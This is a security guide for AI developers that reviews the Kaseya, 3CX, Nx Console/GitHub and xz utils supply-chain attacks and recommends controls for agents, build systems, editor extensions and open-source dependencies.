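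A provider needed to hide its server and install fixes quickly, while its clients needed to restrict the provider's agent and keep backups the provider could not access. An AI developer that manages its own computers has to do all of this, because its IT department runs the console and its researchers' laptops run the agent.

### Which agents may hold administrator rights

The victims were mostly small and medium-sized businesses, many with no IT staff, so the attack is weak evidence of how a hardened organization would have fared. A capable security team might have noticed a job waiting on every computer for over an hour. The attackers also revealed themselves by encrypting everything at once. Sophos saw no apparent effort to steal data, but a spy with the same access could have copied files from only a few chosen machines.

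The case is better evidence about the tools, since an agent's rights do not depend on how good its owner's security team is. An AI developer could divide those rights as follows:

| Kind of agent | Administrator rights | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Yes, on ordinary office computers | Build servers and training machines get a separate console with separate accounts |
| Monitoring | No, a read-only account | Switch off any feature that runs commands |
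| Backup | Only enough to read the data it copies | The account that makes copies cannot delete them |
| Security | Yes | Treat its console as a management console if it can run commands |

Security products need administrator rights to work, which makes their consoles dangerous too. In an earlier series of attacks on service providers, criminals used the console of Webroot, an antivirus product, to download malware onto clients' machines, according to ITPro's *Hackers target MSPs to launch ‘supply chain’ ransomware attacks*. In other attacks in the series, they first uninstalled antivirus and backup software.

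Backups have to work even when every other protection has failed. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* recommends keeping them disconnected from the organization's network but easy to retrieve. A developer can check whether someone with full control of the management console could destroy every copy. If so, the backups will fail in an attack like the one on Kaseya's customers.

Outside contractors need tighter limits than the developer's own staff. CISA advises customers to keep a provider's accounts out of administrator groups, restrict them to the systems the provider manages, disable them when they are not in use, and feed the provider's logs into the customer's own monitoring. A later attack through SimpleHelp, another remote tool, gives some support for independent monitoring. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP customers* reports that the ransomware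 failed at a client that had its own Sophos protection and monitoring, while other clients of the same provider lost data. This is a single case, and Sophos sells that service.

### Which antivirus exclusions to allow

Kaseya required customers to exempt VSA's program folder and the agent's working folder from antivirus scanning. Vendors ask for such exemptions because scanning can slow their products or interrupt the jobs they run. The agent put new files in the working folder before running them, so the attackers' installer arrived in a folder that the antivirus software was configured to skip.

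A developer should refuse to exempt any folder in which a tool writes and runs new files. If the product fails without an exemption, the security team can exempt a single file by its fingerprint and renew the exemption after each update. That takes more work, which is a good reason to ask the vendor for proof that the problem exists. The team should not exempt everything with a valid signature, because the attackers' installer had a valid signature in the name of a transport company, and the ransomware ran inside an old but genuine Microsoft antivirus program.

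Removing the exemptions would not have been enough, because the agent had the rights to change the antivirus settings. The security product therefore needs protection against changes made on the computer, so that only its own console can switch it off. It should also watch for behaviour such as the rapid encryption of many files, wherever that happens. Sophos says its protection against malicious encryption ignores folder exemptions and would have blocked the attack.

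### Who may reach the console, and who approves a mass command

Providers leave their consoles open to the internet so that technicians can log in from anywhere. A company can give its technicians the same freedom by putting the console behind a VPN, and CISA recommends a dedicated one for a provider's connections. The part of the server that the laptops' agents connect to needs the same protection, because Huntress suspected that the flaw in VSA let the attackers pose as a legitimate agent. A VPN can have flaws too, but an attacker would then have to get through two products.

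A small developer could reasonably rent the console from the vendor instead. Kaseya's hosted customers had the fix before the attack, and Kaseya found no evidence that any of them were compromised. But a hosted console is normally reachable from the internet, and a break-in at the vendor could expose every customer at once. A developer with its own security team would do better to run the console itself for its most important machines.

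The usual rule for mass commands is that a second person must approve any job sent to more than a set number of machines, and that the job runs on a small group first. This helps against a careless or dishonest technician, or a stolen password. It would not have stopped the July 2021 attack if VSA itself had enforced it, because the attackers wrote their job directly into the server's database. The check has to happen somewhere the console does not control. Ideally, the agent refuses any command not signed with a key kept on another system. If the vendor does not offer that, the developer can split its computers among several consoles with different administrators, so that no single server can command them all.

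The approver should come from outside the team that runs the console, and someone must be available at night and on holidays because emergencies sometimes require a mass command within minutes. About two hours after the ransomware appeared, Huntress pushed a "vaccine" through its own agent to block it on its partners' machines, although it worried that the attackers might rename their file or that the vaccine might interfere with Huntress's own software. Huntress was probably right to act, but like the attackers, it used a privileged agent to change many customers' computers at short notice. An emergency procedure should let one named person approve such a command, alert the rest of the security team automatically, and require a review the next day.

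Alerts about the console also need to go somewhere an intruder cannot delete them. VSA automatically emailed some providers when the attackers disabled their administrator accounts, moments before the ransomware went out. An email like that should page the person on call, who should then have authority to disconnect the server at once. Whoever reconnects it must first clear the queue of waiting jobs, because a server that went down during an attack may still hold jobs that would encrypt more machines.

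## Keeping an infected employee computer away from the build system: 3CX, 2023

An attacker who cannot reach a company's servers from the internet can start with an employee's computer. North Korean hackers got into 3CX, which makes business telephone software, after an employee installed an unrelated program at home. In May 2026 another group reached GitHub through a programmer who contributed to Nx, a set of tools for building software. Each attack was a cascading compromise that depended on a login stolen from one person's machine.

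### From a discontinued trading program to a signed phone app

Banks and their clients used X_TRADER to trade futures. Its maker, Trading Technologies, retired the program in April 2020 after 18 months' notice but still offered it on its website two years later. By November 2021 hackers had broken into the company and signed an altered copy with its certificate, according to journalist Kim Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* in Zero Day. The website offered that copy until August 2022, and Trading Technologies counted 97 people who downloaded it.

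One of them worked at 3CX. Nobody has explained why the employee wanted a defunct program for professional traders, which needed a Trading Technologies account to work. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* summarizes what happened next, as reconstructed by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that 3CX hired to investigate:

1. The employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer, and malware in the installer gave the attackers administrator rights over it.
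2. They took the employee's 3CX login from that computer.
3. Two days after the infection, they used the login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN.
4. They collected more credentials inside and moved between machines with a publicly available tool, which they had given the file name of Microsoft's antivirus program.
5. They reached the build systems for both the Windows and the macOS versions of 3CX's desktop app and installed malware on each.

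MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) says the employee ran X_TRADER inside 3CX's corporate environment. 3CX's account is probably the right one because it is firsthand and more specific. The difference matters because 3CX could have controlled what its staff installed on office computers, but not what they installed at home.

Customers began downloading the corrupted desktop app in March 2023. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2023) warned that the malicious activity came from files with a legitimate 3CX signature. MITRE reports that the malware waited a random period of one to four weeks, then fetched icon files from a GitHub page. The attackers had hidden the addresses of their command servers in these files. The malware then downloaded a program that collected browser history and details of the computer.

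3CX had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Its chief executive, Nick Galea, thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the malicious version (CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of 'Alert Fatigue' For Cybersecurity*). According to Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023), the attack could have been bigger than SolarWinds, but the attackers went after only a handful of cryptocurrency firms. The security firm Kaspersky found their main backdoor, Gopuram, on fewer than ten machines (Securelist's *Not just an infostealer* (2023)). Kaspersky sees only the computers that run its products, so the full number may be higher. MITRE also lists defence companies among the targets. Zetter found no evidence that the attackers stole any cryptocurrency before security firms exposed them.

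Mandiant attributes the attack to a group it calls UNC4736 and has high confidence that the group is linked to North Korea. Kaspersky blamed Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, with medium to high confidence. Kaspersky had tracked the Gopuram backdoor since 2020, when it found it at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia on the same machine as malware already tied to Lazarus. Mandiant investigated inside 3CX's network, while Kaspersky worked from its own customers' computers, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a North Korean link.

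Mandiant said this was the first time it had found concrete evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. Trading Technologies rejected that description, telling Zetter that it had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with the company (Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). The two companies had no contract, but 3CX let an employee's home computer, or at least the login saved on it, into its network. Any software the employee installed there could therefore become a way into 3CX without appearing on a list of 3CX's suppliers.

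The attackers may not have been looking for 3CX. Symantec, another security firm, found the altered X_TRADER at two energy organizations and two financial trading firms, and did not know whether the attackers had done anything there. A niche trading program is an unlikely way to reach a telephone company, so the attackers probably set out to infect financial firms and recognized the value of a software maker after infecting one. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant expected more victims and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, worried that some did not yet know they were compromised.

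### From a JavaScript package to GitHub's internal code

The attack that reached GitHub took a week. On the evening of 11 May 2026 (UTC), attackers published malicious versions of the TanStack packages. Seventy-seven minutes later, an Nx contributor downloaded one of them while installing the dependencies of a project outside Nx, according to the Nx team's *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026). The package launched a program that searched the machine for credentials, including the token that GitHub's command-line tool keeps after a user logs in.

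Less than a minute after the installation began, the attackers used the stolen token to change code in an Nx repository. They added an automated job designed to extract the secrets that Nx's pipelines shared, and made it look like the work of a trusted bot. Then they deleted records of pipeline runs in several repositories. News of the TanStack compromise came out that night, but Nx did not realize it was affected, because its own repositories were clean and nobody there knew that a contributor had installed the package while working on something else.

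On 18 May the attackers published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft's extension marketplace accepted the upload under the contributor's name, and its automatic checks found nothing wrong. Hsu does not fully explain how the attackers were able to publish it. The last recorded use of the stolen token in Nx's logs was on 16 May, two days before the upload. The attackers may have used the token to obtain a separate publishing credential, since their first change to Nx's code was meant to collect secrets of that kind.

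The poisoned extension looked and worked like the real one. When a programmer opened the editor, the extension also ran a hidden command that fetched a credential stealer from a change the attackers had planted in Nx's official code repository. According to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), the attackers disguised the command as a setup task for MCP, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other tools. The stealer looked for password vaults, cloud keys, npm and GitHub credentials, and the configuration of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code.

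Sources disagree about how long the extension was available, mostly because they start the clock at different moments. Hsu's timeline gives these times for 18 May:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Microsoft's marketplace registers the upload |
| 12:33 | The extension goes live on Open VSX, a second marketplace |
| 12:36 | An automatic email about the upload reaches an Nx maintainer |
| 12:47 | The maintainer withdraws the extension from Microsoft's marketplace |
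| 12:48 | Microsoft's marketplace registers the withdrawal |
| 13:09 | Nx withdraws the extension from Open VSX |

Security Boulevard counts 18 minutes from the upload to the registered withdrawal. Hsu's summary gives about 11 minutes, the time the maintainer took to act on the email. The 18-minute figure is the better measure of exposure on Microsoft's marketplace. The extension stayed on Open VSX for about 36 minutes. A company checking its own machines should use the whole period from 12:30 to 13:09, as Nx advises.

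Microsoft counted 28 installations of the poisoned extension, and Open VSX recorded 41 downloads. Nx's telemetry showed about 6,000 activations, a different measure that may also include automatic updates. One affected machine belonged to a GitHub employee. TeamPCP, the group that had attacked TanStack, claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and GitHub called the figure "directionally consistent" with its own findings (Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026)). GitHub's first statement did not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0.

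GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company detected the compromise the day it happened, isolated the device, and replaced its most important secrets by the next day. GitHub had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside its internal repositories, though some of those repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. Eight days after the breach, GitHub announced that it was also replacing the key that signs updates to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines. It did not say that anyone had stolen the key. An attacker who had it could have signed a fake update that customers' servers would accept, extending the compromise to those customers.

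The TanStack compromise affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, as well as OpenAI and Mistral, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension*. By then, criminals routinely used the kind of attack that Mandiant had called a first in 2023.

### Which computers may reach which

3CX could have stopped the attack most easily at the VPN. A VPN can require proof that the connecting computer belongs to the company, usually a certificate whose private key is locked in a chip inside the machine. An attacker with a stolen password would then also need control of a company laptop. If 3CX had required this, the login the attackers tried two days after infecting the employee's home computer should have failed, whatever the employee had installed on it. The same rule might have kept out the SolarWinds attackers, if the SEC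 is right about how they got in.

The rule requires the company to provide a laptop to everyone who needs the internal network, including contractors. It also has to cover less obvious ways into the company's systems. Employees sometimes let a web browser sync saved passwords from their office computer to their home computer, and many companies now keep code and documents on websites that don't require a VPN. An AI developer should apply the device check to those websites too, starting with its code host.

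An office laptop can also pick up malware, so the build system needs protection from the office. At 3CX, the attackers got from the VPN to two build systems by gathering credentials along the way. 3CX says it later set out to rebuild its network, starting with a dedicated, hardened and isolated build environment. In practice, isolation means that a build machine accepts no login that also works on an office computer. The few people who administer it use separate machines only for that work, with no email or web browsing. Failed builds can be harder to diagnose when engineers cannot log in, but copying the build logs to a place they can access solves most of this problem.

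Isolating the build machines would not have helped Nx, because a modern pipeline builds whatever the code repository specifies. Someone who can change the repository's automation can therefore run commands on the build machine without logging in to it, and the attackers did this within a minute. A developer should restrict permission to edit the pipeline's instructions as tightly as accounts on the build server.

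GitHub's command-line tool had left the stolen token where any program running under the contributor's account could get it. Nx's practice was to keep the token in a password manager that released it only when needed, but nobody checked whether contributors did this, and this one did not. Nx now forbids using the tool directly. A password manager gives less protection while it is unlocked. Hsu notes that the poisoned extension could take the contents of any 1Password command-line session that was active when it ran.

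The contributor made a small mistake that is common among AI researchers, who often try out other people's code on the laptop that holds their work credentials. An AI developer can give its researchers a disposable virtual machine for outside projects, with no work logins and no route to the internal network, so that there is nothing worth stealing if a malicious package runs there. This would have stopped the Nx chain of compromises on 11 May, before the attackers had anything to use. Researchers will only use the disposable machine if it starts in seconds, so the security team should focus on making it start that fast.

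Former employees' accounts need the same attention. In September 2026 CrowdSec, a security company, said that someone had used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026). Replacing current employees' laptops does not remove this risk. When an employee leaves, the company should cancel the account's tokens on the last day of work as well as close the account, because tokens can remain valid after the password stops working.

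### Which editor extensions to allow, and when they may update

Security teams often pay less attention to code editor extensions than to software with a conventional installer, but an extension generally runs with the same rights as the person using the editor. It can read that person's files, start other programs and connect to the internet. VS Code updates extensions automatically unless someone turns this off. Because the exposure window was only 18 minutes, an automatic update is a likelier explanation for what happened on the GitHub employee's device than the employee choosing to install Nx Console just then, though GitHub's statements do not settle it.

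The Canadian cyber centre recommends that high-security environments disable automatic extension updates and enforce an approved list of developer tools. Disabling automatic updates would probably have protected GitHub. An approved list would have protected it only if the list specified versions as well as products, because Nx Console was a legitimate tool that a reviewer would have approved. Version 18.95.0 had also passed the checks on Microsoft's marketplace, including a basic malware scan.

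A developer can combine the two measures by keeping its own internal store of approved extensions and allowing editors to install only from there. Someone copies each new version into the store after it has been public for several days. The poisoned Nx Console was gone from both public marketplaces within 39 minutes of the upload, so it would never have reached the store. The store has to serve every editor in use, because a policy covering only VS Code would still let other editors install from public marketplaces. Cursor, an AI code editor derived from VS Code, can run the same extensions, and the poisoned Nx extension was available from Open VSX for longer than from Microsoft's marketplace.

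This delays security fixes too, so the store needs a way to release urgent ones early. It should also offer few extensions, because engineers collect them over the years and forget about them, and each one adds a publisher whose account an attacker could take over. A reasonable starting point is to allow only extensions that several people use and to remove the rest from machines that can reach sensitive code. For a team working on model weights or training methods, the inconvenience is small compared with losing a few thousand internal repositories.

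Plug-ins for AI coding assistants belong on the same list because they can also run commands for the programmer. The attackers evidently expected a setup task for such an assistant to look normal.

### Why one person should not be able to publish

Before the attack, any core contributor could publish a new version of Nx Console alone. Nx already required a second person's approval for its main products but had not got round to adding the rule for Nx Console. It now requires approval from a reviewer who did not start the release. With that rule in place, the attackers would have needed a second person's credentials, and GitHub's employee would not have received a poisoned version. This was probably the most valuable control Nx lacked, because it would have worked even after a contributor had installed malware and had a token stolen.

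A release-age delay might have worked even earlier. The outside project the contributor was installing required packages to be at least seven days old, but it specified an outdated version of its installer, pnpm, which silently ignored the setting. A developer has to test such a rule by trying to install a newly released package and checking that the installation fails.

Two-person approval can be bypassed if a contributor also holds a personal credential that can upload straight to the marketplace, because the upload skips the pipeline where approval takes place. If contributors can change the approval rule, an attacker with one account can also switch it off. Approval also depends on the second person checking something, and the most useful check is whether the team had planned a release that day. A maintainer caught the poisoned extension within minutes of the email because no one had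 told them to expect a new version.

Requiring a colleague to approve each release would have done little for 3CX. The attackers corrupted the build systems behind releases that 3CX intended to make, so the colleague would have seen the expected versions and changes and approved them. 3CX needed to compare independent builds, as SolarWinds began doing after its own attack. An AI developer that ships an app needs both safeguards, since it cannot know in advance whether an attacker will steal a publisher's login or alter a build.

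Approval would have helped at the start of the 3CX chain if the attackers used Trading Technologies' own systems to build or sign their copy of X_TRADER. Nobody knows whether they did. The company had turned off the servers that ran the product, so its investigators had little to examine. Any request to sign a new copy of a program retired in April 2020 should have triggered an alert. When a company retires a product, it should take down the downloads and remove the product from its signing system at the same time. If Trading Technologies had taken down the download, an employee looking for X_TRADER in 2022 would have found nothing to install, unless the attackers had put the file back.

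Publishers should also make sure they are alerted to every release under their name, including those they did not make. Microsoft's marketplace emails the publisher after each upload, but Open VSX does not, and the Nx maintainer thought to check Open VSX only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace. A developer can write a small monitor that compares the releases under its name on each marketplace and package registry with its list of approved releases, and pages someone when they differ.

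### When security software objects to a trusted program

On 22 March 2023, a week before the attack became public, the security firm SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of 3CX's desktop app. SentinelOne (2023) reported later that month that its software had stopped the corrupted installers from running and quarantined them by default. Some customers complained on 3CX's forum that their phone app had disappeared. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that the moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne for this and told customers to take it up with that company.

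Galea later said that 3CX had tested the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, and considered the alarm false after getting an all-clear. But VirusTotal mainly shows whether those products recognize a file as malicious. SentinelOne had flagged the app's behavior when it ran, and new malware can easily pass a VirusTotal scan but still be caught by how it behaves. Rebuilding the app on a clean machine and comparing the files would have been a much better check, though it would have taken longer.

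Customers also assumed the alerts were mistaken. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel told CRN that many had seen security products wrongly flag legitimate software before, and they expected 3CX's app to be on their machines. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a call centre that complained of having no phones for a day because Palo Alto Networks' security product was blocking the app. By the same account, other customers overrode the block and regretted it. The company has an interest in telling this story, but it also admits that its own researchers needed almost a day to work out what the product had detected.

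CrowdStrike was the first to establish that the alarms were real and published its findings on 29 March. 3CX disclosed the compromise the next day and told customers to uninstall the app. Because the malware waited at least a week before contacting its operators, a customer who trusted SentinelOne's alarm on 22 March and removed the app might have stopped the malware before it sent anything.

Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security staff, gave CRN the best argument against treating every alarm as real. Security tools raise many more false alarms than true ones, experienced analysts know this, and a full emergency response to each would constantly disrupt the business. A developer with a large network could not respond that way every time, but it can reserve the strict rule for when a security product flags the *behaviour* of widely installed or highly privileged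 software soon after an update. Such alarms are much rarer, and the few true ones can point to very damaging compromises.

For an alarm of this kind, the security team should leave the block in place, keep a copy of the file, and look for the same version on other machines. It should then ask the vendor what the flagged behaviour is for, and treat the alarm as false only if the vendor examines the file it shipped and explains the behaviour. Reassurance from support staff, a valid signature or a clean VirusTotal result is not enough, because 3CX's customers could have had all three. The team should also ask other customers whether they have seen the same alarm, since reports from several companies about the same new version in the same week are far stronger evidence than one report.

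A vendor's first explanation of an attack may be wrong, even when it is carefully considered. On 30 March 3CX blamed an outside library bundled with its app, and TechTarget, citing the company's advisory, reported that 3CX's development environment had not been directly breached. Three weeks later Mandiant's investigation found that attackers had gotten into both build systems. A customer who believed the first account and waited for a version without the bad library would have been relying on the same compromised machines to produce it.

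A block is easier to keep in place when staff have something else to use. 3CX had a web version of its phone client, which it later promoted as the preferred option for more customers. A call centre that had tried the web version beforehand might have lost an hour instead of a day. An AI developer should know what would replace each program its work depends on. Otherwise the person on call will face pressure to override the block before anyone has examined the file.

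A software developer will sometimes receive these complaints about its own product. 3CX admitted that its handling of alerts had needed significant improvement. It opened a dedicated forum, which staff monitor around the clock, and now marks each alarm as under review, a false positive or confirmed. Customers still have to contact their antivirus vendor first, as moderators told them to do in March 2023, but 3CX now investigates the alarm too. An AI company with a desktop app could go further by giving one person on each shift the authority to stop downloads of a new version as soon as independent customers report alarms about it.

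Nx limited the damage by reacting quickly, but it had missed evidence of the attack for a week. Its maintainer treated a routine email as a sign of an attack and withdrew the extension within 11 minutes. The attackers had begun their first mass deletion of pipeline records a little over a minute after the contributor installed the TanStack package, and Nx's audit log had recorded it. Nx now monitors the log for such deletions. An alert on 11 May would have given it six days to cancel the token and replace its publishing credentials before anyone uploaded the poisoned extension.

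## Judging an open-source maintainer and a release: xz utils, 2024

Whoever corrupted xz utils in 2024 didn't need a stolen login, unlike the hackers who got into 3CX and GitHub, because the project's maintainer had willingly shared the right to publish releases. Other programs use its compression library, liblzma, to read and write compressed files. A company that buys software can question the vendor and write the answers into a contract, but with a volunteer it usually has only a record of past work and the release itself to judge.

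### How a stranger became the maintainer

Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, had maintained xz utils since 2009, and by 2021 the project saw little activity. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to its mailing list on 29 October 2021, and more patches followed. The matching GitHub account was already nine months old, and Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, notes that it had contributed to other projects from the start. One of those contributions replaced a printing function in a library called libarchive with a less secure one, and libarchive accepted the change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) leaves open whether that change was connected to the later backdoor.

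In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and said that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might get a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

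Someone probably organized this pressure. The journalist Brian Krebs found that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else, even in leaked databases, and they did not return to the mailing list. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages. They counted eight newcomers to the list during 2022, after the project accepted Jia Tan's first change, six of whom were active only in that period. But they found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts, and some of the eight may have been users with a question.

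The handover took most of a year. Jia Tan was adding changes directly to the repository by December 2022. Collin built his last release on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next one, version 5.4.2, on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022. Either way, the attacker published ordinary releases for at least eleven months before corrupting one.

Jia Tan also began receiving reports of problems. In late 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached them both. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected the alerts from a free Google service that tests open-source programs with malformed input. In January 2024 the project's website moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan could edit it. Collin says in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), his page about the incident, that only he ever had access to the project's older site and its own code server.

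Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name Jia Tan, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the attack, that nobody may ever do so. Some people looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes. In his review, also published by Tukaani, Collin gives mundane explanations for the odd ones, such as one person entering a change in another's name with permission. The time zones are therefore weak evidence about where the attacker worked.

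### How the backdoor got into the login server

The attacker targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets administrators log in to a Linux machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify sshd to tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises a machine's services, when sshd is ready. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which at the time loaded liblzma, so any code in liblzma ran inside the program that decides who may log in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't make this modification, so the backdoor couldn't reach sshd on those systems.

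The attack had five steps:

1. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a change that let liblzma pick the fastest version of a checksum function as it loads. The change looked like a small speed improvement, but it gave later code a chance to run very early, before the system locks certain tables in memory.
2. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the payload to the repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data.
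3. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle of source code that distributions download. The archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository.
4. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the payload from the test files and built it into liblzma. It did this only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, the two most common formats.
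5. On a user's machine, sshd loaded the library at startup, and the payload replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys.

The replacement function checked for data that only the holder of one private key could have produced. According to Przymus and Durieux, that person could run commands on the server before logging in, or log in with any password. The server worked normally for everyone else. Other attackers could not have used the backdoor, and a company scanning its servers from outside would have had trouble detecting it.

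Each hiding place looked normal for a compression library. Developers test such a library on damaged files. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's notes had explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no other source, so reviewers had no text to read. The one oddity was that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files. The extra script didn't stand out, because maintainers' tools routinely generate scripts when they assemble an archive.

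The backdoor required both the script and the files in the repository. Collin describes the files still in the repository as harmless without the script. A Debian (2024) mailing-list post written soon after the discovery makes the same point to people who thought the whole backdoor had been in the archive.

### Where it spread and who noticed

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0 |
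| 26 February | Debian adds it to its unstable edition |
| 27 February | Jia Tan starts emailing a Fedora packager about putting it in Fedora 40 |
| 5 March | Debian's testing edition takes it |
| 9 March | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised payload |
| 27 March | Debian moves to 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Andres Freund warns Debian, which goes back to an older version |
| 29 March | Freund tells the public, and Red Hat confirms that the backdoor was in Fedora's development edition and the Fedora 40 beta |

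The attacker seems to have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer with no known connection to the attack proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the route into sshd. On 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors that the payload caused in the library. Jia Tan published a false fix, then replaced the two test files with versions that did not cause the errors, saying this made the files easier to reproduce. In late March Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history backed the request.

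Debian, Fedora and openSUSE all distributed the corrupted versions, but only in test or development editions. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a post by a Debian packager on Optimized by Otto, concludes that few actual users received them. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor, and they think the attacker timed it for Red Hat's commercial release at the end of April. The emails about Fedora 40 are firmer evidence of what the attacker wanted, since they show Jia Tan asking for the corrupted version to be included in that release.

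Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while investigating something else. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on his Debian systems used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The payload spent most of that extra half second searching memory for the functions it had to replace. Freund first suspected a break-in at Debian, then found the altered script in the xz project's own archives.

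The payload was hard to investigate this way because it stayed inactive if someone started sshd from an ordinary terminal session, and it detected some debugging tools. As with the SolarWinds backdoor, an engineer running a quick test in a lab might have seen nothing. Freund saw it because he was measuring a system in normal use and investigated an unexplained half-second delay. A security team can copy that part of his method with little effort by recording how long logins take and how much processor time its main services use, then asking someone to explain any jump after an update. This check would still miss a payload that ran fast enough to avoid causing a noticeable jump.

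After the disclosure, Debian shut down its build machines and rebuilt them from its stable edition. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin then reviewed nearly three years of Jia Tan's work, found eight malicious changes, and published clean releases on 29 May.

More than a year later, copies of the backdoor were still publicly available in container images, which are ready-made bundles of a program and the system files it needs. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security firm Binarly, reports 12 infected images that Debian had published on Docker Hub, the main public collection. Others had built on these, bringing the total to more than 35. The true number is probably higher, because Binarly searched only a small part of Docker Hub and only for images based on Debian. Binarly asked for the Debian images to be removed, but they stayed up. The practical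 danger is small, because an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container that runs a login server, which few containers do.

At least two of the infected images have names suggesting people used them to run build pipelines. An AI developer could check its stored images for xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in an afternoon. It should search the contents of each image, since a list of packages installed on its servers would miss images that nobody has started for a year.

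### Which signs deserve attention

#### One maintainer

Like most open-source projects, xz utils had a single maintainer, Collin. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast's website, reports that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in one large catalogue have one maintainer. The catalogue doesn't list the number of maintainers for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten of the projects with a known number depend on one person. Even among the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month, about half had one maintainer.

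Having a single maintainer is too common to serve as an alarm, but it can help a developer decide where to look first if the security team also considers what the package can reach. A company might use several hundred packages with one maintainer, but probably only a few dozen of them run inside a login server, a build machine or anything else with high privileges. liblzma would have been on that shorter list only if someone had traced what sshd loads on the company's own distribution, because OpenSSH's documentation would not have mentioned it.

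#### Pressure to hand over

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides the xz attack into stages and treats the pressure on Collin as a warning sign in itself. But users are often rude to volunteers, and no one has counted how many honest projects receive messages like Kumar's. A more specific sign was that people with no history in the project emailed Collin within weeks of one another, and all wanted a new maintainer when a suitable candidate was already there.

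An attacker can also get control without pressuring the maintainer, so a developer who watches only for angry emails will miss some cases. In 2018 a volunteer named Tarr gave publishing rights for a popular JavaScript package to a stranger, who used them to distribute malicious code. Tarr said the stranger had looked like someone trying to help, according to Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects*. Sharing rights was normal at the time, and a well-known 2013 blog post advised giving them to anyone who sent in a change.

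#### A newcomer who rises fast

Nealon tested whether Jia Tan's behaviour stood out in the public record, using xz utils and 19 other projects that systemd depends on in some way. One filter selected people who had recently joined a project and soon approved their own changes without review. It narrowed the 1,996 people who had proposed changes to Jia Tan and three honest contributors. The other filter selected people who had written a large share of a project's changes in a small part of its lifetime. Jia Tan had written 17% of the changes to xz utils while present for 12% of its history. That filter also left Jia Tan and three honest contributors.

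Only one honest person appeared on both lists, a contributor who worked for a large technology company and had taken over a text-matching library after meeting the previous maintainer in person. An investigator could have cleared all five honest people in an hour or two using public information, mostly by checking an employer's email domain or a list of maintainers.

These are good results for such a simple method, but Nealon built the filters from what was already known about Jia Tan, so they were bound to catch him. An attacker who has read the paper could use a second fake account to approve each change. The workload also grows with the number of projects. If the same ratio held for 500 projects, either filter would flag about 80 honest people. A company with a few analysts could check that many once, but probably not every month.

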